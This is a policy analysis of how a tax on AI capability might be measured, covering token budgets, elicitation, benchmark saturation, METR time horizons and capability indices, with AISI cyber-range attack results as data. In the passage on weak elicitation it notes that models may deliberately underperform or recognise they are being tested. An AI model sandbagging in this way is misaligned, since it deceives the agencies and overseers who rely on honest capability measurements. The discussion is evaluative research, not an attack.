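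Gains are similar on longer exercises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One involved a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Getting this improvement required no particular technical skill, so anyone who could pay for the tokens could do it.

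Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress on the industrial system was much slower, and the most recent models in the study averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work took billions. AISI estimates that a human expert needs about 20 hours to complete the company-network range. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

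A token budget could unintentionally raise the effective threshold of the example levy. If 40 of the 200 tasks needed more tokens than the budget allowed, every model would fail them. A developer would then owe the charge only if its model passed 100 of the remaining 160 tasks, or 62.5%.

Extra tokens raise scores much less on some tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large budget on a difficult programming test added 0.3 points. On a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. The budget may therefore matter less for a tax based on written biology questions, although prompts and reasoning settings would still matter.

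### A charge per hour of time horizon

A legislature might prefer to base the tax on the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, testers plot success against task length, fit a curve and find where the curve passes through 80%.

AISI estimated the frontier horizon for hacking tasks, as of July 2026, at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a tax charged 10 million dollars a year for each hour of horizon, the developer of a frontier model would owe 20 million dollars if the agency used the smaller budget and 140 million if it used the larger one. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which would raise the bill from just under 7 million dollars to 40 million.

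The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. Earlier in 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in the collection took a human 12 hours and that only six took eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate therefore seems to extend the fitted curve beyond the tasks that produced it, and the best models were already scoring close to 100% on the longest of those tasks. A developer facing the larger bill would have good grounds for disputing the exact number of hours, but would find it harder to argue that 2 hours was right.

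The token budget also affects how fast the tax grows. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months under the small budget, they would double about every three months under the large one. After a year, the bill for the best model would be about five times as high as at the start under the small budget, and about fourteen times as high under the large one.

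### A budget fixed by law

The simplest solution would be for legislators to write the test procedure into the statute, including the token budget, control software, prompts and number of attempts. They could define capability as the score under this procedure, just as they could make the 200 tasks themselves the legal standard. A score of 45% with 2.5 million tokens would then be correct by definition, even if the model could reach 60% with 50 million.

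A fixed limit on the tester's effort has advantages for a tax. A second laboratory could repeat the test and expect a similar score. Developers could estimate their bills before release, and a court would not have to decide whether the agency had tried hard enough. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and simple software when it tracks progress over time, to keep the results comparable. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at low budgets are also informative about misuse by people with few resources.

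A fixed budget's main drawback is that it tends to understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive generations of models and found that newer ones mostly gained by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On some tests they also used fewer tokens for tasks within their reach, but this was less consistent. Much of the newer models' advantage therefore appears only at large budgets. A tax meant to rise with capability would charge too little for the models that matter most, and the shortfall would grow with each generation.

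The token budget used in testing could also determine which of two competitors pays the tax. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports experiments in which the models' ranking changed with the number of tokens they could use. Suppose model A scores 52% with 2.5 million tokens and 56% with 50 million, while model B scores 45% and 65%. If the tax threshold is 50%, only A's developer would owe tax if the test used the smaller budget, even though B is the better hacker when someone is willing to spend more. Both developers would owe tax if it used the larger one.

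A fixed budget also becomes less realistic as prices fall. If the price of a token drops by 90%, an attacker who could afford 5 million tokens can now afford 50 million. The legislature could let the agency raise the budget every year to reflect this, but some developers would then owe more for a model they had not changed. The higher bill seems defensible if the tax is meant to follow what an attacker can do with the model at a realistic cost. The agency would need to announce each increase before the tax year began.

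Cost is a weak argument for a small token budget. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about 10 dollars each on average and never more than 60. At those prices, running 200 tasks eight times each would cost about 16,000 dollars, and at most 96,000 even if every run cost 60 dollars. Both sums are less than 0.1% of a 100 million dollar charge. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, but even if the average cost rose a hundredfold, the total would be 1.6 million dollars per model.

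### Charging on the curve or at the plateau

Instead of choosing a single token budget, the agency could average the scores at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens and base the tax on the result. This would require little extra testing, since one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget. A developer would also gain less from tailoring its model to one budget.

But an average needs weights, and weighting the five budgets equally implies that attacks with 1 million tokens matter as much as attacks with 100 million, which somebody would have to justify. METR describes a more elaborate version that subtracts the cost of the tokens from the value of a higher score, and notes that it requires a judgment about how much each is worth. For a tax on dangerous hacking, that judgment would have to depend on how much attackers are likely to spend, which nobody knows very well.

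The agency could instead measure how many tokens a model needs to reach a score of 50%, and charge more when the number is lower. This is closer to what matters to an attacker, which is the cost of a successful attack. But METR points out that such a measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the chosen score. The agency would treat these models as harmless for tax purposes, and which models fell into this group would still depend on the largest budget in the test.

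AISI is working on a different solution, which it calls a minimum informative budget. The tester keeps raising the budget until further increases no longer help the model complete harder tasks. The score at that point would be closer to the model's true capability than a score from a small fixed budget, and a tax based on it would not need to be redrafted for every generation of models.

It is unclear whether the best models reach a point where more computing stops improving their performance. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes performance levelling off past a certain number of tokens in every release period examined. But in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four AI systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though each additional token helped less. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some models now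 keep improving when given more computing than they used on any task in training, and that this makes dangerous-capability tests much harder.

The agency would also need a rule for deciding when the curve is flat enough to stop testing. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the score rises by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this rate from the last doubling of the budget, where the threshold equals a rise of only 0.3 points. In a test of 200 tasks run eight times each, that is about five successes out of 1,600 attempts. A few lucky successes late in the test could make the agency extend it, so a tax would need a looser rule, such as stopping when a doubling adds less than 2 points.

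Even with a looser rule, different models would get different budgets, and their developers might call that unfair. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets within a large shared range. A statute could combine the two ideas by setting one generous budget for all models each year, based on where the scores of the previous year's best models levelled off. If those scores had not levelled off, the agency would choose the largest budget it considered realistic for an attacker and accept that the score was too low. This would keep the test repeatable while limiting how far it fell behind newer models.

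### The developer's interest in a weak test

Developers already have some reasons to test their own models thoroughly, since they may want to find dangers before the public does and a high score can help sell a model. A capability tax would give them a strong financial reason to prefer a weak test. If a model's true capability were 52%, weak elicitation that lowered its score by 3 points would save the developer $100 million under the threshold charge and $6 million under the proportional one.

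The example levy has an agency run the tests, which prevents the simplest abuses. A developer that ran its own tests could stop improving the software once the score fell below the line, or submit the lowest of several results. But the agency would still need the developer's help, because the developer knows which settings work best, how tools must behave for the model to use them well, and how to keep the model on task through a run of 50 million tokens. If the developer answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, the score would be low and would look the same as one caused by a lack of ability.

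The unit of the budget also gives developers ways to lower their scores. METR notes that testers can measure expenditure in money, tokens or time. If the limit is in dollars, a developer could reduce the number of tokens available in the test by raising its own prices. A limit in tokens avoids this, but a developer could then benefit from making a model that uses more tokens for the same work. Customers' dislike of such a model would discourage this, but perhaps not enough when 100 million dollars in tax depends on one or two points.

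Weak elicitation need not be the developer's doing, since models may also underperform deliberately or recognise that they are in a test.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers be required to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were not good enough. A tax law could adopt the disclosure rule with a milder penalty. Developers would have to give the agency their best internal scores and the settings that produced them, and the agency would repeat its own test with those settings.

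That rule would catch a developer whose own engineers had already reached 60% on similar tasks. It would also make thorough internal testing expensive, because every improvement in elicitation could raise the tax. A developer that never tested how well its model could hack would have nothing to disclose. The tax would then weaken the tests that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

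Paying independent testers for results might work better. The agency could give several teams access to the unrestricted model and pay each team for every additional task it got the model to pass within the statutory budget. The developer could not then lower the score simply by staying quiet. The teams would still need the developer to hand over the unrestricted model, and each extra team with access to the sealed tasks would make a leak more likely.

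## What happens when models outgrow the test

Extra effort by the tester can raise a model's score only while the test still contains tasks that the model fails. If a model passes all 200 of the example levy's tasks, better software and a larger token budget can't raise its score, and a more capable model would score the same. Researchers use the term saturation when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. A score at the ceiling shows only that a model is at least capable enough to reach it.

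Under the proportional charge, the bill stops rising at 200 million dollars. A developer that releases a much better hacking model the next year owes another 200 million. The agency may not notice the problem from its error figures, because a score near the ceiling looks unusually precise. For a single run of 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 points at a pass rate of 50% but only 1 point at 98%. That smaller error applies only to the pass rate on these tasks, not to how the model would do on harder ones.

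A threshold charge works much better, provided the threshold is well below the ceiling. A model that passes 196 tasks is 96 above the example levy's threshold, too far for any plausible random error to put it on the wrong side. As models improve, fewer of them score near 50%, so there should be fewer disputes. Eventually even small, cheap models will exceed the threshold, and the charge will become a flat fee for every covered model. That may be acceptable if the threshold marks a fixed level of danger, although each additional capable model adds less danger when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

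A tax threshold close to the maximum score is much less safe. Suppose the legislature sets it at 95%, and 12 of the 200 tasks have faults that make them impossible to pass. The highest possible score is then 94%, so no developer will ever owe the tax.

### How quickly tests fill up

By the spring of 2026, models were close to the maximum score on AISI's hacking tasks. With only 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it passed the sixth every time once the testers removed the token limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate time horizons. The limit keeps the test usable by restricting what the models can do. A tax agency could keep its own test usable in the same way, but it would be basing the tax on a figure it knew was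 too low.

Harder exercises may not stay useful much longer. On AISI's simulated industrial network, earlier models completed fewer than two of the attack's seven steps on average, but a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 widely used text-based tests as highly or very highly saturated. For each test, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in the scores. The saturated share was 43% among tests released in the previous two years and 55% among those more than five years old, though that difference could be due to chance.

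The figure of nearly half probably overstates the problem for a tax. Five models that all score about 60% can count as saturating a test under this measure, but a proportional charge would still rise if a better model came along. The measure also makes a very large allowance for uncertainty, treating a test of 200 tasks as if it had only about 14. A test would therefore still count as highly saturated if five models' scores were spread over 11 points near the middle of the scale. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks instead, the order of the tests changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The rest must have moved to less saturated categories, because the allowance for uncertainty was smaller.

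Their results on what delays saturation are more useful to an agency. Tests with more tasks resisted saturation better, and so did tests written by experts. Keeping the tasks secret made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 tests were private. Secrecy protects the agency against leaks, but there is no reason to expect it to slow the general improvement of models.

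### METR's time horizon

METR's measurements of time horizons are the best-documented case of a test running out. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled human a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

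**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a skilled human needs. The fitting program chooses h and β for each model to make that model's recorded passes and fails as likely as possible. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

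Tasks that a model passes about half the time give the most information about h, and the newest models have few such tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 passed 94% of attempts on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed a human completing just five of those.

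Determining the upper end of the curve requires tasks that the model fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows this with a different set of tasks, which the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, roughly an eighth of the original.

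METR calculates the uncertainty in a horizon by repeatedly drawing random selections of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. METR wrote in January 2026 that these intervals have historically run from about half the estimate to about twice it, and have widened as models complete more of the test's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the test being nearly saturated.

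The developer of Opus 4.6 would owe 120 million dollars a year at a tax rate of 10 million dollars for each hour of the 50% horizon. The bill would be 53 million at the low end of the interval and 660 million at the high end, more than twelve times as much.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A tax agency whose tests had the same limit would have no defensible figure for the models subject to the most tax.

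### Several bills for one model

Even with the tasks and the model's results fixed, the analyst's choices can change the bill by tens of millions of dollars. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the horizon comes out too high. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On a bill of 150 million dollars, a 20% cut would mean a refund of 30 million.

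Later that month, METR published a note testing how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Across eleven alternative curves and fitting methods, the estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models, which are further from the test's upper limit, are generally less affected.

One experiment in the note reveals a problem for a tax: a model's measured horizon can fall when its record improves. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and there were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it at the long end. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.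 The developer would owe 30 million dollars less under the hourly charge.

A legislature could fix one slope for all models in advance, so that an extra pass would always raise a model's measured horizon. METR found that a single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Estimates for most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. If so, a few legitimate passes would have added about 48 million dollars to the tax bill.

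The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest times are more likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

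*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. So it isn't clear whether the overall bias from human times favours the developer or the tax authority.

For Opus 4.6, the choices that METR tested would produce these bills:

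| Analysis | 50% horizon | Bill at $10m an hour |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours | $120m |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | $90m |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | $76m |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | $72m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | $53m |

Most of the alternative analyses give estimates inside METR's published interval, which is good enough for METR's purposes. METR mainly wanted to know how fast time horizons grow, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A tax bill depends on one model's time horizon in one year, and that estimate changes most between versions.

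A statute could prescribe the tasks, the human times and the curve, just as it could a token budget. The 12-hour figure would then be correct by definition. Most of the 95% interval would no longer matter legally, because it mainly reflects which tasks happened to be in the test. But once a model passes nearly every task, its horizon depends on the shape of the prescribed curve beyond the longest task, where there are no results to check it against.

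### Longer tests

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR has done twice in 2026. In January it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated".

The second expansion came in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks are much longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At 10 million dollars per hour of horizon,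 a 40-hour horizon would cost 400 million dollars a year.

However, most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates. The tax bill for the leading models would therefore depend on someone's judgement of how long a person would have taken, and a developer could easily find an expert who would give a lower figure.

METR also added tasks without a definite answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff judged none of them useful, so scores on this kind of task can still rise a long way. But a tax based on those scores would depend on the opinions of a few graders.

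Both problems affect the example levy less. It uses pass rates, so the agency doesn't need to know how long tasks take people, and even a very hard hacking task can end in a flag that a program can check. The agency would still need people who can write tasks that the best models fail.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Changing the test changes what a given score means, even if the agency only removes tasks that have become too easy. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks no longer help compare models, but they still count towards the pass rate. Suppose 40 of the example levy's 200 tasks are this easy, and a model passes those and 60 others. It scores 50% and its developer owes 100 million dollars. If the agency deletes the 40 easy tasks, the same model passes 60 out of 160, or 37.5%,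 and its developer owes nothing. The agency would have to lower the threshold from 50% to 37.5% to keep it at the same capability.

When the agency brings in new tasks, it has to measure how much harder the new test is, because it cannot work out the equivalent line by subtraction. It can do this in two main ways. The first is to run the same models on both tests. If models that average 50% on the old test average 30% on the new one, a 50% line should become 30%. The second is to keep some tasks in both tests, as exam boards often do with questions when they replace a paper. If this year's models do 10 points better than last year's on the shared tasks but 5 points worse on the test as a whole, the new test is harder by roughly 15 points.

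The tasks shared by the old and new tests have been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If they did leak, this year's models will seem to have improved more than they really have, and the agency will overestimate how hard the new test is. It will then set the tax threshold too low and charge some developers that should owe nothing.

METR's January expansion suggests how well such links might work. METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, revising 53 of them, and added 73 new ones. Despite this overlap, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR switched testing software at the same time, but it attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so that the quantity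 it estimates has shifted slightly.

The seven models for which METR lists both estimates stayed in the same order, so old horizons could in principle be converted to new ones, but the conversion would not have been very accurate. The estimates for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the nearest models below and above GPT-5, rose by 29% and 11%. Interpolating between those two would have put GPT-5 at about 170 minutes instead of 214, and its bill under the hourly charge at 28 million dollars instead of 36 million.

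To link scores on the old test to scores on the new one, the agency needs models that pass some tasks and fail others on both. If it waits until every current model passes the whole old test, their results can only show that the new test is harder. Older models would still fail some of the old tasks, but they may fail almost everything on the new test. The agency therefore has to introduce the replacement while the old test still works, when spending money on a new one seems hardest to justify.

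A threshold charge avoids much of this work. The threshold stays fixed as long as the agency keeps using the old tasks, and the agency has no reason to drop them just because models have saturated them. It would still have to replace tasks that leak or whose software breaks, but it could do so gradually and with tasks of similar difficulty.

A proportional charge has to keep rising as the most capable models improve. The simplest way would be to keep the old tasks, add harder ones and charge a fixed sum for each task passed. Adding 200 harder tasks at the same 1 million dollars per task would raise the maximum to 400 million. No developer's bill would fall, and a developer whose model passed none of the new tasks would owe the same as before. This method doesn't require linking the old and new tests, but it assumes that a hard task should cost the same as an easy one.

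### Bills for earlier years

If the law for 2027 says that a developer owes the charge when its model passes half of that year's tasks, a better test in 2028 does not make the 2027 bill wrong. GPT-5's 55% increase would be a reason to charge more from the next year onwards, but not to bill more for past years, since the developer could not have known which tasks METR would add later.

METR's fitting mistake is different because the program did not follow the published method. A developer that had paid tax on the inflated figure would have a strong claim to a refund. The same goes for a grader that rejected correct answers. Such corrections can also raise a tax bill, because the penalty that inflated the horizons of strong models tended to lower those of weak ones. A rule that allowed only refunds would be easier on developers, but the agency would have to repay overpayments and could not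 collect underpayments.

Reopening a bill also requires evidence that may no longer exist. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others would have needed major changes to the control software. A tax agency could require developers to keep a working copy of each taxed model until the year's bill becomes final, which in the United States generally happens three years after the return is filed. The agency should also store the record of every attempt, so that it could fix a grading error or refit a curve without running the model again. A change to the tasks would still require new runs.

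### Scheduling replacement

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test designers decide at the outset when they will revise, expand or retire a test. A tax statute could require the agency to commission harder tasks for the next tax year once any covered model passes 80% of the current ones. That threshold should be set relative to the highest attainable score, because faulty tasks can hold every model below 100%. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible to pass, no model can reach 80% and the requirement will never take effect.

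At the pace Faisal reports, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If the best model now passes half of the tasks that take a person a working week, next year's test would need tasks of about ten weeks for the best model to pass only half. Software tasks may not be a perfect guide to hacking, but AISI's trend for hacking is similarly fast.

A charge based on hours would require timing people on those tasks. Three people on each of 50 ten-week tasks would need 1,500 weeks of skilled work, or about 29 years. At 4,000 dollars a week, this would cost 6 million dollars, which is affordable compared with a levy of 100 million dollars per model. The delay is harder to accept, because the best models' horizon would have grown by more than half by the time the first people finished.

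A trial run of the new tasks, before they count towards tax bills, would reveal faults, provide data for linking the old and new tests, and give developers notice of what they might owe. But a year-long trial would use up most of the time before models outgrow the new test, so the statute would probably have to limit the trial to about three months.

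## Whether differences between scores can carry tax rates

The example levy's proportional charge adds 2 million dollars for each percentage point, whether a model's pass rate rises from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. This makes sense as a tax on capability only if each point represents the same amount of capability, and even a perfectly accurate pass rate would not establish that.

### Kinds of scale

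The usual classification of measurement scales came out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members debated for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". How much information numbers carry depends on how people assign them.

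An ordinal scale only ranks things. On the scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means a harder mineral, but equal gaps between numbers need not mean equal differences in hardness. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero.

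Stevens distinguished the scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. The last column below applies his distinction to taxes.

| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | Charge it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Mineral hardness | A fixed sum for each band |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius | A rate per point above a stated line |
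| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | A rate per point from zero |

A statement about a measured quantity is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails this test because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 68 is not twice 50. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, describes this principle as a rule limiting the statistics that researchers may use.

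### A rate per point

A pass rate measures the number of tasks passed on a ratio scale, so a model that passes 100 tasks has passed twice as many as one that passes 50. It is a much weaker measure of hacking ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* argues that counts of right answers are only ordinal because the items vary in size. One hacking task may need a single well-known trick and another a dozen linked steps, but each adds one to the count.

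The relative size of two score differences depends on the scale used. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, from 0 to 0.41. Going from 85% to 95% raises them by 1.21, from 1.73 to 2.94. Both improvements are 10 percentage points, but the second is about three times as large in log-odds.

Converting the scores to log-odds keeps every model in the same order, so it is a permitted rescaling of an ordinal score. Under the proportional charge, each improvement costs the developer 20 million dollars. If the agency instead taxed log-odds and set the rate so that the first improvement still cost 20 million, the second would cost about 60 million. The agency cannot tell from the record of passes and fails which charge is right.

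Under a rate per point, the people who choose the tasks similarly affect how much tax a given improvement adds. Suppose half of the 200 tasks are easy and half are hard. Model A passes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, while model B passes 90% and 50%. They score 50% and 70%, so B's developer pays 40 million dollars more. With 160 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, the same models would score 68% and 82%, and B's developer would pay 28 million dollars more. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* compares benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of the range and compresses others.

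Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's classification neglect both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens accepted that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, although his rules forbade it. Useful results are a fair defence of this in research, where a later experiment can reveal that the averages were misleading. Checking a tax rate in the same way would require measuring the harm that models do.

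A legislature can still charge a million dollars per task, and the amount owed would be definite. But it could not defend the tax by saying that a developer who pays twice as much has a model that is twice as capable.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have a version of this problem when they compare candidates who sat different papers. Their main tool is item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on a single line. For AI models and tasks, the usual formula is:

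**P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

C is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and the slope a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the chance of success is 50%. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a is 1 for every task. An AI model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty then has a 73% chance of passing, and one whose ability is two units above has an 88% chance.

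The equal steps in the Rasch model come from the way its formula is written. One more unit of ability adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of passing every task, easy or hard, so the model seems to supply the equal steps that a pass rate lacks. But the formula can be rewritten by replacing every ability and difficulty with e raised to that power. Three AI models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 then have "strengths" of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which are not equally spaced. Their chances of passing are unchanged, and each is now the AI model's strength divided by the sum of its strength and the task's new difficulty.

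This version predicts the same chance of success as the other for every model on every task, so no test result could support one over the other. The tax bills would still differ. A charge per unit of ability taxes the two steps between the models equally, while a charge per unit of strength taxes the second step 2.7 times as much as the first.

Real tasks also have different slopes, so one unit of ability adds more to the log-odds on some tasks than on others. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, adds that the S-shaped curve is itself a convention. Other curves can fit benchmark results just as well, and each would space the models differently. Unless the analyst assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, the results establish only the order of the models.

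An agency could try to select tasks with equal slopes, so that the Rasch model fits well. Lewis thinks this is possible in principle, though hard. The result would be a proper scale of how well models answer test questions, but scores on it might not be proportional to how well models do what the questions are about.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI applies item response theory across many benchmarks at once. Its *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that this allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, even years apart.

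Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats each benchmark as one large task in the formula above and estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. Epoch publishes the average of that range and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change.

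Epoch then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

The zero on this scale is arbitrary. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch changed the units. Suppose a legislature wants GPT-5's developer to owe $100 million. If it charges for every point above zero, the rate is about $670,000 a point, and the developer of Fable 5.2 owes $116 million. If it charges only for points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, the rate is $5 million a point, and the developer of Fable 5.2 owes $220 million.

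A statute could set the score from which taxable points are counted, provided the points are equal in size. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on its index should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also warns that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index. As in any application of item response theory, whether the points are equal depends on the assumed curve.

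Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor issue for the overall picture of AI progress. The scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so most reasonable changes to the curve would preserve the general trend. But a different curve could change the gap between two closely matched models, and if tax is charged per point, that gap determines how much more one competitor pays than another.

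Scores can also change after the tests are over. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for other models can move the score of a model whose own results have not changed. GPT-5 is an exception: its score is 150 by definition, so its own bill would never change. The formula that describes the noise cannot handle benchmark results of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The scores are sensitive to the value that replaces 100%, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). A result of 100% is consistent with any ability far above the benchmark's difficulty, so the data give no reason to prefer 99.9% to 99.99%.

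A more basic problem with using the general index to tax hacking ability is that it includes almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a cyber version that adds 34 of them. Epoch scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, and says they cannot show long-term progress in a domain. If hacking ability improved twice as fast as general ability, a charge per point of the cyber index would largely fail to reflect the faster pace.

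### Hours or doublings

Time horizon looks more promising because its unit is hours, which have a true zero. A model with a 16-hour horizon can complete tasks four times as long as a model with a 4-hour horizon, at the same success rate. That does not settle what the tax should be:

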